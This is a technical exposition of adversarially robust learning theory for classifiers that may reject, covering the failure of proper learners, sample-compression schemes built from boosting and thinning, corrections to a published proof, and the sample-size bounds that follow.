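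The construction needs 2^(n−1) perturbations of each xᵢ besides xᵢ itself, because half of the strings have a 1 at position i. An interval on the real line has more than enough points, so the perturbation map can be the usual one, all points within a distance r. Ashtiani, Pathak and Urner (2020) observe in *Black-box Certification and Learning under Adversarial Perturbations* that the resulting failure of proper learning occurs even in one dimension. The classifiers, however, are unusual, since each errs only at isolated points that no clean example reveals.

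### Why every proper learner fails

A rich robust loss class rules out the ordinary proof. Montasser and colleagues show the stronger result that no proper learner works, however carefully it chooses its output. A learner is proper if it always outputs a member of H.

The construction uses 3m points and keeps only the classifiers whose string has exactly m ones. Each of these classifiers can be fooled near exactly m of the points, called its weak points. The data distribution is uniform over some 2m of the points, all labelled +. The classifier whose weak points are the m points with probability zero has zero robust risk. The learner receives m draws and has to avoid weak points among the other 2m points.

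The learner can avoid the points it has seen, but it knows only that at least half of the others are in the support. If all supports of 2m points are equally likely, then on average at least m/2 of the 2m support points are weak points of the output, so its average risk is at least 1/4. Some distribution must then be at least this bad for the learner. Since the risk can't exceed 1, the risk for this distribution is above 1/8 with probability at least 1/7.

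With m = 100, there are 300 points, of which 200 can occur. A sample of 100 draws contains about 79 different points. That leaves about 221 unseen, of which about 121 can occur. If a learner places its 100 weak points among the unseen ones, about 55 of them will be points that can occur. The learner then has no robust error on the training sample but a robust risk of about 27%.

A larger sample would solve this problem by revealing which points occur. Montasser and colleagues therefore combine such groups of classifiers, one for each sample size m and each with its own points, into a single class. Classifiers from one group answer − at the clean points of all other groups, so a learner gains nothing by choosing from a different group. The combined class still has VC dimension 1. But for any proper learner and any m, there is a distribution on which the learner fails with m examples, so no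 sample size works for all distributions.

Ashtiani and colleagues identify the missing information as the probability, for each member of H, of drawing an input whose label the adversary can change. A learner that knows these probabilities can discard every member for which the probability is positive and return any remaining one that fits the labelled sample. In the realisable setting, this works with about (d + ln(1/δ))/ε labelled examples, up to logarithmic factors. In the example with 300 points, the learner can tell from these probabilities which points occur.

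In that example, a learner that may output a classifier outside the class can achieve zero robust risk by taking a majority vote of any three different members. No two members answer − at the same point, so the vote answers + everywhere. The vote is not in the class, because every member has m weak points.

The counterexample does not show that RERM fails for the classes people use. Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a proper learner succeeds whenever H has finite VC dimension and so does the class of regions where the adversary can change the label given by a classifier in H. They believe most natural classes and perturbation maps meet this condition, and give linear classifiers with norm balls as an example. Montasser and colleagues left open whether the gap between proper and improper learning occurs for particular neural network architectures. Adversarially trained networks have much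 higher robust error on new data than on training data, but the counterexample alone does not establish that the lack of uniform convergence is the cause.

### The same failure with rejection

Suppose a class of selective classifiers has the combined class just described as its labelling functions h_c, and its only rejecting function h_r never rejects. At any perturbed input z, "neither y nor ⊥" then means "not y", and since U(x) contains x, the robust loss with rejection equals the ordinary robust loss. Every proper learner therefore fails on this class too, although d_c = 1 and d_r = 0. A guarantee for all classes of selective classifiers must therefore allow the learner to output a classifier outside the class.

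We can remove the difficulty by adding one rejecting function that accepts the clean points of every group and rejects everywhere else. A labelling function from the group whose points occur answers + at all of that group's clean points, so together with this rejecting function it has zero robust loss with rejection. A proper learner would succeed on all the distributions above if it always chose this rejecting function and a labelling function that fits the clean training examples. But RERM might still choose the function that never rejects.

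A small VC dimension v of the loss class T(H) does not justify RERM, because the functions in T(H) take the perturbed input as an argument instead of taking the worst case over U(x). For the never-rejecting class, the loss on each triple depends on the labels of two points, the clean one and the perturbed one, so N triples have at most 2N + 1 loss patterns. This is fewer than 2^N once N reaches 3, so T(H) has VC dimension at most 2, while the robust loss class has infinite VC dimension.

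*Two Heads are Better than One* (Palumbo, Guo and colleagues, 2023) is the preprint of the 2024 paper that defines the two learning settings for selective classifiers. Its Theorem 4.2 states that, in the realisable setting, an algorithm "outputs h ∈ H" with risk at most (2^v ln m + ln(1/δ))/m. For the never-rejecting class, the bound is at most 3% when m = 1,000 and δ = 0.1. But for every proper learner there is a distribution on which its risk exceeds 12.5% with probability at least 1/7, which is greater than δ, so the theorem is false as literally stated.

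The proof in the appendix outputs a majority vote over members of H, which need not belong to H. However, the definitions of learnability and of a compression scheme both require the output to be in H. Dropping this requirement from both definitions fixes the problem, since neither learnability nor the compression bound needs it.

### Why ordinary compression of the perturbed points does not work

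For the loss without rejection, there seems to be a shortcut, which is to enlarge the sample by adding (z, y) for each example (x, y) and every z in U(x). A classifier has no ordinary error on the enlarged sample exactly when it has no robust error on the original. One could then apply an ordinary compression scheme to the enlarged sample, keeping k points and rebuilding from them a classifier that fits all the others.

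But some of the k points may be perturbations, and the compression bound requires original training examples, as *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning* (2020) also stresses. Keeping the original example in place of the perturbed one satisfies the bound, but the input to the reconstruction map then no longer specifies which perturbation the scheme selected.

For thresholds on the line, the loss of information is harmless. The ordinary scheme would keep the leftmost point of the enlarged positive sample, which is q − r if q is the smallest positive training example. The reconstruction map is given r, so it can compute this point from q. For a general class, no fixed rule locates the selected perturbation, so the scheme has to encode its position in U(x) in extra bits. If U(x) is infinite, no fixed number of bits can encode every position.

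If each U(x) has at most u elements, log₂ u bits identify one of them. The number of possible picks rises from m^k to (mu)^k, and the bound becomes

risk ≤ (k ln m + k ln u + ln(1/δ)) / (m − k).

With m = 10,000, k = 20 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1.9% without extra bits, 3.3% for u = 1,000 and 4.6% for u = 1,000,000. The dependence on u is the same in a general result from *Sample Compression Scheme Reductions* (2024), which proves that an ordinary scheme whose size is a function of the VC dimension yields a robust one larger by a factor of order log u.

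The logarithm of u is small only if u is moderate. Palumbo and colleagues test their method on CIFAR-10, whose images have 3,072 colour values, and let the adversary change each value by up to 8 steps out of 255. If the adversary uses whole steps, an image can have up to 17^3072 perturbations, and identifying one takes about 12,600 bits. Even a scheme that kept a single example would have a risk bound of 87% at m = 10,000.

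The scheme needs only enough bits to distinguish the perturbations it might have to identify. If a fixed search procedure finds a wrong answer after at most q yes-or-no replies from the classifier, the replies can lead to at most 2^q different points, so q bits identify the one it found. In a related result, Ashtiani and colleagues prove that a robust learner needs few examples if the class has a suitable compression scheme whose output stays in the class, and if an adversary can use few queries to find a wrong answer whenever one exists.

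Rejection adds a further difficulty, which also ruled out CycleRobust. A perturbed point has two acceptable answers, but an ordinary compression scheme allows only one, so each perturbed point has to stay attached to its clean original. The construction that overcomes both difficulties keeps small groups of original examples, runs RERM on each group and takes a vote, without ever specifying a perturbed point.

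## How is a robust classifier with rejection rebuilt from small subsamples?

Moran and Yehudayoff (2015) proved in *Sample compression schemes for VC classes* that every class of finite VC dimension has a compression scheme whose size does not grow with the sample. Their scheme trains a classifier on each of several small subsamples and takes a majority vote. Its size can be exponential in the VC dimension d, though Cai and colleagues have since constructed a scheme of order d² log² d for the ordinary loss. Montasser and colleagues adapted the vote to the robust loss in 2019, and Palumbo and colleagues then adapted it to classifiers that may reject. The proof in the appendix of Palumbo and colleagues' 2024 paper has three slips, which the steps below correct.

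The rebuilt classifier is a vote over N classifiers, each of which RERM produces from n training examples. The number n depends only on v, the VC dimension of the loss class T(H), and N depends only on v*, its dual VC dimension. The scheme therefore keeps at most nN examples, however large m is. It remains to prove that, whenever some member of H has no robust error on the sample, there are N subsamples for which the vote of the resulting classifiers also has no robust error on the sample.

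### Triples instead of examples

For each training example (xᵢ, yᵢ) and each point z in U(xᵢ), form the triple (xᵢ, z, yᵢ). A selective classifier h errs on a triple according to the function

T(h)(x, z, y) = 1 if h(x) ≠ y, or if h(z) is neither y nor ⊥, and 0 otherwise.

This is the robust loss with rejection for a single choice by the adversary. A classifier has zero robust loss on an example exactly when it errs on none of that example's triples. The triple includes the clean input x because the classifier must predict y at x, but may either predict y or reject at z.

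The examples are split into triples because a classifier can have a robust error on most examples and still be useful in a vote. The class of VC dimension 1 with one classifier for every string of zeros and ones illustrates this on 100 training examples, all labelled +, whose perturbation sets do not overlap. For each 1 in its string, a classifier answers − at one point near the corresponding example, and no other classifier answers − at that point.

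Suppose RERM receives four of these examples. It must return a classifier whose string has zeros at those four positions, but the string may have ones at the other 96. That classifier makes a robust error on 96% of the training examples. If RERM always returns such a classifier, every subsample of four leads to the same error rate.

But no two of these classifiers err at the same point, so a vote of any three different ones has no robust error on any of the 100 examples. Each classifier is wrong on 96% of the examples but on only a small fraction of the triples.

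### One classifier for every subsample

The construction runs RERM on every subset of n training examples. In the realisable setting, some classifier in H makes no robust errors on the whole sample, and so makes none on any subset. RERM therefore returns a classifier that makes no robust errors on the subset it was given, although it may make many elsewhere.

Let Ĥ be the set of all classifiers obtained in this way. Ĥ is finite because it has at most one classifier for each subset of size n, and there are at most (em/n)^n such subsets. In the example with 100 points and n = 4, each of the 3,921,225 subsets gives a different classifier.

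RERM must be a fixed, deterministic rule because several members of H may have no robust error on a given subset. If RERM didn't always choose the same one, the reconstruction map could run it on the right examples and obtain the wrong classifier.

Nobody could carry out this step for a sample of realistic size. With m = 10,000 and n = 10, it would require about 2.7 × 10³³ runs of RERM. Montasser and colleagues acknowledge the same problem in their version and leave open whether a polynomial number of runs would be enough. The amount of computation doesn't affect the risk bound.

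### A finite set of representatives

There are usually infinitely many triples, but only finitely many classifiers in Ĥ. We can group the triples by which classifiers in Ĥ err on them. If Ĥ has M classifiers, this gives at most 2^M groups. We choose one triple from each group as its representative.

In any vote over members of Ĥ, the same number of voters err on every triple in a group, so if few voters err on each representative, few err on any triple. This lets the construction handle infinite perturbation sets without approximating U(x) by a grid or assuming that nearby points receive similar answers.

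The dual VC dimension gives a much better bound on the number of groups than 2^M. Each triple defines a function on Ĥ that assigns 1 to a classifier if the classifier errs on that triple and 0 otherwise. These functions have VC dimension at most v*, so by Sauer's lemma there are at most (eM/v*)^(v*) groups when M ≥ v*.

In the example, at most one classifier in Ĥ errs on each triple. The triples therefore form 3,921,226 groups, one for each classifier and one for the triples on which no classifier errs. The sample has only 100 examples, so the representatives can far outnumber the examples they come from.

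### Every weighting has a good subsample

For any weights on the representatives that add up to 1, some classifier in Ĥ errs on representatives with a total weight below 1/9.

To prove this, we draw n of the representative triples at random according to their weights and apply the ordinary uniform-convergence argument to the loss class T(H), with the triples as its examples. If n is a large enough multiple of v, then with positive probability every function in T(H) that is zero on all n drawn triples has weighted error below 1/9. Therefore, at least one set of n triples has this property.

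The procedure then replaces each of these triples with the training example it came from and runs RERM on those examples. If several triples come from the same example, it adds any other training examples until there are n. The resulting classifier has no robust error on these examples, so it errs on none of their triples, including the n drawn ones, and its weighted error is below 1/9.

This step removes the perturbed points from the scheme. An ordinary learner would need the drawn point z to be correct at z. RERM needs only the clean example x, because a classifier that avoids robust error on x avoids error at every point of U(x), including z. The scheme therefore doesn't need the extra bits that an ordinary compression scheme would use to record z.

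This step is consistent with the failure of RERM on the whole sample, which can occur even when v is 2, because the two results concern different averages. A classifier has a robust error on an example if it errs on at least one of the example's triples, and a small v does not control this worst case. In this step, the weights are fixed before RERM chooses its classifier, and the error is averaged over individual triples. In the example with 100 points, each classifier errs on one representative, so for any weighting some classifier has a weighted error of at most 1/3,921,225, even though it has a robust error on 96 examples.

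### Boosting

The good classifier found so far depends on how the representatives are weighted. Boosting, developed by Schapire and Freund, combines classifiers chosen for different weightings into a list that does well on every representative. Palumbo and colleagues use a version called α-Boost, as did Montasser and colleagues.

Each of the R representatives starts with weight 1/R. In every round, the procedure picks a classifier from Ĥ whose weighted error is below 1/9. If the classifier gets a representative right, the procedure multiplies that representative's weight by e^(−2α), for some fixed α. It then rescales all the weights to add up to 1. Representatives that earlier classifiers got wrong gain weight relative to the rest, so later classifiers have to get most of them right.

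To see how many rounds are enough, follow one representative through K rounds, and let c be the number of times the chosen classifier gets it right. Without rescaling, its weight would fall to e^(−2αc)/R. But more than 8/9 of the total weight shrinks in each round, so rescaling raises every weight by a factor of at least e^(2α(1−α)·8/9). No weight can exceed 1 at the end, and this gives

c/K ≥ (8/9)(1 − α) − ln R/(2αK).

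Montasser and colleagues give the same inequality with 2/3 in place of 8/9. With 8/9, α = 1/16 and K equal to 144 ln R, rounded up, the right-hand side is at least 5/6 − 1/18, or 7/9. The inequality is strict because the weighted errors are below 1/9. Fewer than 2/9 of the classifiers therefore err on each representative, and hence on each triple.

The weights have to be on triples because boosting over whole examples would require a subsample whose classifier has a low weighted robust error. In the example with 100 points, no such subsample exists when all examples have equal weight. Montasser and colleagues do boost over whole examples in their proof for the agnostic setting, but they already have a robust learner from the realisable setting to supply the classifiers.

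Moran and Yehudayoff obtain their list without any rounds, using von Neumann's minimax theorem. The same argument works here, applied to a game in which one player picks a representative, the other picks a classifier from Ĥ, and the first player wins if the classifier errs on that representative. For any distribution over the representatives, some classifier in Ĥ errs with probability below 1/9. By the theorem, there is then a single distribution over Ĥ such that a classifier drawn from it errs with probability below 1/9 on every representative.

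The minimax theorem thus keeps the share of erring classifiers under 1/9, compared with under 2/9 for boosting. But it guarantees only that suitable probabilities exist, which is enough for a compression scheme, and these may be spread over all of Ĥ. Boosting gives an explicit procedure and a list of known length.

### Thinning out the voters

A vote over all K classifiers from boosting makes no robust errors on the sample, but the number of examples to keep can grow with m, because K is proportional to ln R and R can grow with m. In the example with 100 points, the formula gives 2,187 rounds, although three voters are enough.

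Drawing N of the K classifiers at random and letting only those vote does not guarantee a smaller vote if we bound the failure probability by summing over all R representatives. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of erring voters on a single triple changes by 1/18 or more with probability at most 2e^(−N/162). These bounds sum to less than 1 over the R representatives once N exceeds 162 ln(2R), which is more than the 144 ln R classifiers we began with.

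Moran and Yehudayoff solved this problem by replacing the sum over representatives with uniform convergence in the dual class, where the classifiers are the points and the triples are the functions. A random sample of classifiers then represents the whole list accurately for all triples at once. The sample size needed is proportional to v* divided by the square of the permitted deviation. With a permitted deviation of 1/18, N is a constant multiple of v* and doesn't depend on m, R or the number of points in U(x).

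When the draw succeeds, the share of voters that err on any triple is below 2/9 + 1/18 = 5/18. Since this happens with positive probability, some choice of N classifiers has the property, and the compression map can search for one instead of relying on a random draw.

A draw from the minimax distribution can be much less accurate. The share that errs starts below 1/9, so it can rise by 2/9 and stay below 1/3, or by 7/18 and stay below 1/2. These deviations are four and seven times 1/18. Because the number of voters depends on the inverse square of the deviation, the bound on N falls by a factor of 16 or 49.

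When the perturbation sets are finite and small, the number of voters can be bounded without the dual VC dimension. If each U(x) has at most u elements, there are at most mu triples, so R is at most mu. Montasser and colleagues use this to obtain a bound that depends on the logarithm of u. With m = 10,000 and u = 1,000, boosting needs at most 2,322 voters. If the voters are instead drawn from the minimax distribution and just under half of them may err, Hoeffding's inequality and a union bound over the triples show that 54 are enough. The number of voters still grows with the logarithm of m, but it may be much smaller than a number based on v*, which can be exponential in v.

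### A vote with three possible answers

Without rejection, each voter gives one of two labels, and a point is safe if fewer than half of the voters are wrong there. Rejection adds a third possible answer, and two of the three are acceptable at a perturbed point, so the acceptable votes may be split between the correct label and rejection.

Palumbo and colleagues use the voters' most frequent answer as the output. This is safe if, on every triple, fewer than a third of the voters err. At the clean input x, more than two thirds then answer y, so the output is y. At the perturbed point z, fewer than a third give a wrong label, and more than two thirds either answer y or reject. At least one of these two answers therefore gets more than a third of the votes, which is more than any wrong label gets.

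One third is the best possible limit for this rule. Suppose that 45% of the voters give the wrong label at a perturbed point, 30% give the right one and 25% reject. Although 55% of them give an acceptable answer, the most frequent answer is the wrong label. The wrong label is also the most frequent answer when 34% of the voters give it, 33% give the right one and 33% reject.

A stricter rule avoids the problem by outputting a label only if it has more than half of all the votes, and rejecting otherwise. This rule is safe whenever fewer than half of the voters err on each triple. At the clean input, more than half answer y, so the vote outputs y. At the perturbed point, no wrong label can have more than half of the votes, so the vote outputs y or ⊥. The argument works for any number of labels.

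Each rule has zero robust loss on the training sample when its conditions hold, but either can do better on new inputs. If 45% of the voters are right, 30% wrong and 25% reject, the most frequent answer is correct, while the stricter rule rejects, which counts as an error if the input is clean. If instead 45% are wrong, the stricter rule avoids accepting a wrong answer. Both rules have the same compression bound if they keep the same number of examples.

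Voting separately on the two parts of a selective classifier, its labelling function and its rejecting function, is unsafe. Suppose that at some perturbed point 2% of the voters accept and give the wrong label, 49% accept and give the right one, and 49% reject. Suppose also that the labelling functions of the rejecting voters all give the wrong label, which is harmless as long as those voters reject. Then 51% of the labelling functions give the wrong label and 51% of the voters accept, so the two votes together output the wrong label, although only 2% of the voters err. Similar examples exist for any positive share of erring voters, so each voter must combine its two parts into a single answer before the vote.

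The choice of rule also affects how accurate the earlier steps must be. The table compares the constants in the three constructions. Each share is the proportion of voters or weights that are wrong.

| Step | Moran and Yehudayoff | Montasser and colleagues | Palumbo and colleagues, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible answers | two labels | two labels | two labels and ⊥ |
| Weighted error of one classifier | at most 1/3 | below 1/3 | below 1/9 |
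| Share that errs before thinning | at most 1/3 | at most 4/9 | below 2/9 |
| Deviation allowed in thinning | 1/8 | below 1/18 | below 1/18 |
| Share that errs in the final vote | at most 11/24 | below 1/2 | below 5/18 |

Palumbo and colleagues need the smaller shares only because their vote outputs the most frequent answer. With the stricter rule, the constants of Montasser and colleagues would be enough for classifiers that reject. Each subsample could then be smaller, since a weighted error below 1/3 requires fewer examples than one below 1/9.

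### What the scheme keeps

The compression map keeps the training examples in the N chosen subsamples and records which examples belong to which subsample. Both can be stored as an ordered list of nN training examples, where the first n form the first subsample, the next n form the second, and so on. An example that belongs to several subsamples appears several times. The compression bound for ordered lists already accounts for order and repetition, so the record doesn't increase the bound.

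Another way is to keep the union of the subsamples once and store the record in extra bits, as Moran and Yehudayoff do. They show that the record needs at most k log₂ k bits, where k is the limit on the number of kept examples.

In the example with 100 points, the union can have only five members. Five training examples contain five different subsets of size four, and any three of these subsets give three different classifiers, whose vote has no robust error on any of the 100 examples. The ordered list still has 12 entries.

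The record of how the examples were divided matters because the proof guarantees the vote only for the subsamples that the compression map chose. If the same examples were divided differently, RERM would generally return other classifiers, and the proof does not limit how often those would err on the same example.

Everything else in the construction can be discarded: the perturbed points, the representatives, their weights and the classifiers that do not vote. The reconstruction map divides the list into N blocks, runs RERM on each block and combines the results by the chosen voting rule. It needs the class H, the perturbation map U, the numbers n and N, and RERM's rule for choosing among equally good classifiers, all of which are available before sampling. The output is a vote and need not belong to H.

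Instead of carrying out the steps of the proof, the compression map could go through all ordered lists of nN training examples in a fixed order and keep the first one whose vote has zero robust loss on the whole sample. Representatives, boosting and thinning would then be needed only to prove that such a list exists. The search would still have to check each vote at every point of the perturbation sets, which is generally intractable.

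This scheme is not stable in general. If a training example that the map did not keep is deleted, a list that failed because of that example may now pass. If that list comes earlier in the order, the search would stop there and the rebuilt classifier would change. The sharper bounds for stable schemes therefore do not apply, so the factor ln m remains.

### Three slips in the published proof

The 2023 preprint and the 2024 paper contain the same three slips, in the object the scheme keeps, the set of triples it checks, and a fraction in the thinning step. None of the corrections changes the order of magnitude of the scheme's size.

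Palumbo and colleagues end the compression step by defining the output of κ as the set of representatives, and they later apply the reconstruction map to that set. But their own definition requires κ to output a limited number of training examples. The representatives are triples that contain perturbed points, so they are not part of the sample. They can also far outnumber the training examples. The example with 100 training examples has 3,921,226 representatives, and a risk bound based on that number would exceed 100%.

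Their bound, however, uses the size nN, which is correct if κ outputs the subsamples instead. The proof then works because each voter depends only on its own subsample. Montasser and colleagues had correctly described their scheme as an order-dependent function of the original examples used to build the voters.

The choice of triples is a more serious issue. In both their 2024 paper and their preprint, Palumbo and colleagues pair each perturbed point z only with the first training example whose perturbation set contains it. They take this approach from Montasser and colleagues, and it is harmless without rejection. If z is in the perturbation sets of two examples with opposite labels, every classifier that must give a label is wrong on one of them, so this cannot happen in the realisable setting. If the two examples have the same label, they require the same answer at z, so checking one of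 them is enough.

With rejection, two examples with opposite labels can both reach z, as long as the classifier rejects there. This is exactly when rejection makes an otherwise unrealisable problem realisable. With a negative example at −1, a positive one at +1 and a radius of 1.5, as before, both examples can reach every point from −0.5 to 0.5. But when the negative example comes first in the sample, the published proof pairs these points only with that example.

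A classifier could answer − up to 0.5, reject between 0.5 and 1, and answer + from 1 upwards. It would err on none of the triples that the proof checks. But the adversary can move the positive example to 0, where this classifier answers −. The proof leaves out the triple (+1, 0, +), which would reveal the error. A vote could therefore pass every check in the proof and still have a robust loss of 1 on half of this sample.

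The pairing can also miss the rejection of a clean input, even if all labels agree. Suppose the radius is 1 and the sample has positive examples at 0, 1 and 0.5, in that order. Every point within distance 1 of 0.5 is also within distance 1 of 0 or 1, so no triple has 0.5 as its clean input. A classifier that rejects at 0.5 and answers + everywhere else passes all the checks, because they treat 0.5 only as a perturbed point, where rejection is allowed. But 0.5 is also a clean training input, and the robust loss with rejection counts rejecting it as an error.

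Including all triples (xᵢ, z, yᵢ) with z in U(xᵢ) closes both gaps. This does not raise the limit on the number of representatives, which depends on the number of classifiers in Ĥ and on v*, not on the number of triples. The argument about weightings still holds because RERM avoids errors on all triples of the examples it receives.

The remaining slip is in the arithmetic of the thinning step. Boosting leaves fewer than 2/9 of the classifiers wrong, but the next calculation uses 4/9. It also subtracts the deviation of 1/18 instead of adding it, and gives the result as 1/2. The 4/9 probably comes from Montasser and colleagues, whose boosting step leaves at least 5/9 of the classifiers correct. They subtract 1/18 from this share and correctly obtain 1/2.

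If the true figure were 4/9, the proof would guarantee only that fewer than half of the voters err. The most frequent answer could then be wrong, as when 45% are wrong, 30% are right and 25% reject. With 2/9 and the correct sign, the share of voters who err is below 5/18, which is less than a third, so the most frequent answer is right. The stricter voting rule would work even with 4/9.

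## How large is the compressed set, and what risk bound follows?

The compressed set consists of N subsamples of n training examples each. Since n is a constant multiple of v and N is a constant multiple of v*, the size k = nN is of order v v*. It depends neither on the sample size m nor on how many perturbations the adversary can choose from. With this k, the compression bound gives the realisable result of Palumbo and colleagues. Once m exceeds a constant multiple of v v*, the risk is, with probability at least 1 − δ, at most of order

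(v v* ln m + ln(1/δ)) / m.

### What thinning saves

Without the thinning step, all K classifiers from boosting would vote. K is proportional to ln R, where R is the number of representatives, and ln R can be of order v v* ln(m/v). The factor v ln(m/v) comes from the number of subsamples that RERM may receive, and v* comes from Sauer's lemma. The compressed set would then have size of order v² v* ln(m/v), and the risk bound would contain two factors logarithmic in m.

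Suppose v = 5, v* = 64, δ = 0.05 and every unspecified constant is one. With m = 100,000, the scheme without thinning keeps about 15,800 examples and its risk bound exceeds 100%. Thinning reduces the number of examples kept to 320 and the bound to about 3.7%. For a bound of 10%, the scheme needs about 3.2 million training examples without thinning and about 34,000 with it.

### The published sample size

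Setting the risk bound equal to ε and solving for m gives a sample size of order (k/ε) ln(k/ε) + (1/ε) ln(1/δ). Palumbo and colleagues then replace k by a bound in terms of d_c and d_r, the VC dimensions of the labelling and rejecting functions. Their theorem says that in the realisable setting it is enough to have

2^(O((d_c + d_r) log(d_c + d_r))) · (1/ε) log(1/ε) + O((1/ε) log(1/δ))

examples. Halving ε slightly more than doubles this number. Lowering δ is cheap, because ln(1/δ) appears only in a separate term that does not depend on the class. The expensive part is the richness of the class, which appears in an exponent.

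The exponent combines a bound on v, which is at most a multiple of (d_c + d_r) log(d_c + d_r), with a bound on v*, which is at most 2^(v+1). The product v v* is therefore at most v 2^(v+1). Palumbo and colleagues write 2^v instead in their summary of results. The O in the theorem absorbs the difference, but for v = 10 the two values are 20,480 and 1,024.

### How large v can be

If T(H) has VC dimension v, there are v triples on which its functions produce all 2^v patterns of errors. Each triple has one clean and one perturbed input, so together they contain at most 2v different inputs. The labels and rejections at those inputs determine every error, so we can bound v by counting the ways the labelling and rejecting functions can behave on 2v points.

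Palumbo and colleagues use the rough form of Sauer's lemma, by which a class of VC dimension d labels N points in at most about N^d ways. Up to constants, this gives 2^v ≤ v^(d_c + d_r), which leads to the logarithm in their bound on v.

A sharper calculation, which is not in their paper, removes that logarithm. Sauer's lemma also gives the limit (eN/d)^d, which is much smaller when d is large. On 2v points, the labelling functions behave in at most (2ev/d_c)^(d_c) ways and the rejecting functions in at most (2ev/d_r)^(d_r) ways. For a fixed sum D = d_c + d_r, the product of the two is largest when d_c = d_r, so

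2^v ≤ (4ev/D)^D.

Setting t = v/D and taking logarithms gives t ≤ log₂(4et), which fails once t exceeds about 6.04. So v is at most 6.1(d_c + d_r), and the first factor in the published sample size improves to 2^(O(d_c + d_r)).

This bound is optimal apart from the constant if H contains every combination of a labelling and a rejecting function, as Palumbo and colleagues assume. To show this, we can fix one labelling function and consider only triples in which the adversary leaves the input unchanged and the labelling function gives the correct label. A selective classifier that uses this labelling function errs on such a triple exactly when it rejects, so v is at least d_r. If some rejecting function accepts every input, a similar argument shows that v is at least d_c.

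### How large v* can be

The dual VC dimension v* is the size of the largest set of selective classifiers such that, for every subset, there is a triple on which exactly the classifiers in that subset err. Assouad proved in 1983 that v* is below 2^(v+1).

To prove this by contradiction, suppose there were 2^(v+1) such classifiers. We give each one a different string of v + 1 zeros and ones. For each position in the string, we choose a triple that exactly the classifiers with a 1 at that position get wrong. Each classifier's string then shows which of these v + 1 triples it gets wrong. Since every string occurs, the classifiers produce every pattern of errors on the triples, so T(H) would have VC dimension at least v + 1, a contradiction.

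Some classes come close to this limit. One example has eight classifiers that never reject and 256 inputs, one for each way the eight classifiers can label an input. Eight classifiers produce at most eight labelings of any set of inputs, so v is at most 3, while v* is 8. The same construction with 2^q classifiers gives v at most q and v* equal to 2^q.

A large v*, even an exponential one, is a limitation of this compression scheme, not a lower bound on the number of examples that a learner needs. If a class has only eight classifiers, adding up their failure probabilities shows that RERM has a risk of at most (ln 8 + ln(1/δ))/m in the realisable setting. With m = 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.5%, whereas the compression bound with k = 3 × 8 = 24 is 17%.

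For many classes, v* is far below Assouad's limit. Montasser and colleagues note that, for linear separators without rejection, the dual VC dimension is at most proportional to the VC dimension. The earlier counting argument extends this bound to selective classifiers, although the published proof does not include this step.

Let d_c* and d_r* be the dual VC dimensions of the labelling and rejecting functions, and take N selective classifiers. Whether each of them errs on a triple (x, z, y) depends on the label y and on how the N classifiers label and reject x and z. By Sauer's lemma, a single input can produce at most (eN/d_c*)^(d_c*) patterns of labels and (eN/d_r*)^(d_r*) patterns of rejections. A triple contains two inputs and one of two labels, so if all 2^N patterns of errors occur, then

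2^N ≤ 2 (eN/d_c*)^(2d_c*) (eN/d_r*)^(2d_r*).

Solving this as before shows that v* is at most about 13(d_c* + d_r*), provided that the sum is at least 2.

This can help a lot when the classes are halfspaces. Suppose that the labelling function and the rejecting function each divide a ten-dimensional space by a hyperplane. Each of the two classes then has VC dimension 11. Its dual VC dimension is 10, because 11 hyperplanes divide the space into at most 2¹¹ − 1 regions, one fewer than the number of patterns needed for shattering. Therefore v is at most 134 and v* at most 260. With v = 134, Assouad's bound alone would allow v* to be as large as 4 × 10⁴⁰. Taking k as 134 × 260, or about 35,000, a risk bound of 10% requires about 5.4 million examples. This is still a large sample, but k now grows only with the square of the number of dimensions.

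For the ordinary loss, Cai and colleagues avoid the dual VC dimension altogether, so compression as such does not require an exponential size.

### What the bound is worth in numbers

If all we know about a class is v, we have to use k = v 2^(v+1). We again set all constants to one and δ to 0.05. For v = 5, this gives the same k of 320 and the same risk bound of 3.7% as above. For v = 10, k is 20,480, and a risk bound of 10% requires about three million examples.

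The classifiers with two cut points on the line allow a direct comparison with the scheme that keeps one example. We can draw each classifier as a point (a, b) in the plane, where a is the lower cut point and b the upper. The classifiers that make no error on a given triple form a quadrant, open towards the lower left if the label is + and towards the upper right if it is −. Checking how these quadrants can overlap gives v = 3 and v* = 3.

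The table shows the size of the compressed set and the risk bound at m = 100,000 for different amounts of knowledge about this class. Thresholds and intervals have dual VC dimensions 1 and 2, the same as their VC dimensions.

| What we use about the class | v | v* | k | Risk bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VC dimensions d_c = 1 and d_r = 2 | 18 | 2¹⁹ | 9.4 million | none |
| Also d_c* = 1 and d_r* = 2 | 18 | 39 | 702 | 8.1% |
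| Exact v, Assouad's bound on v* | 3 | 16 | 48 | 0.56% |
| Exact v and v* | 3 | 3 | 9 | 0.11% |
| The order of the points on the line | – | – | 1 | 0.015% |

Every row uses the same class and data. Most of the difference between rows comes from loose estimates of v and v*, and the last step comes from a scheme designed for this class.

If each perturbation set has at most u elements, ln(mu) can replace v* in the number of voters, and the size k of the compressed set is of order v ln(mu). For v = 10, m = 100,000 and u = 1,000, k is about 184 and the risk bound is 2.1%. With k = 20,480, the bound at the same sample size exceeds 100%.

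The replacement can help even when u is very large. In the CIFAR-10 example, where an image has 17^3072 possible perturbations, ln(mu) is about 8,700, which is less than 2^(v+1) once v reaches 13. But at v = 13, k already exceeds the sample size.

These figures are optimistic because the constants in the proof are far from one. Under the standard uniform-convergence argument, n has to be about 180v to bring a classifier's weighted error below 1/9. Vapnik and Chervonenkis's original uniform-convergence bound gives about 31,000v* voters if the draw may change the share of erring voters by only 1/18. Drawing from the minimax distribution and outputting a label only when more than half of the voters agree reduces the number to about 410v*.

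Even with the smaller number of voters, the compressed set has about 24 million examples when v = 5 and v* = 64. A risk bound of 10% would then require about five billion training examples. A more careful analysis could lower the constants considerably. As stated, the theorem shows that finite VC dimensions are enough for learning with rejection, but it does not give a usable risk bound for a particular classifier.

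### When no classifier in the class is perfect

In the agnostic setting, every member of H may make robust errors on the training sample, so the scheme cannot start from a classifier with zero loss. David, Moran and Yehudayoff solved this problem for ordinary losses in *On statistical learning via the lens of compression* (2016), which uses an agnostic version of compression to show that learnability is equivalent to a form of compression.

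The method first finds a member of H with the fewest robust errors and removes the examples on which it errs. The remaining examples form a largest subset of the sample on which some member of H has zero loss.

We then apply the realisable scheme to the remaining examples. The rebuilt classifier has no robust error on them, so even if it errs on every removed example, it makes no more errors on the full sample than the best member of H. The reconstruction map is unchanged and needs no record of which examples we removed. However, finding those examples can be very hard, since minimising the number of training errors is NP-hard for halfspaces even without an adversary.

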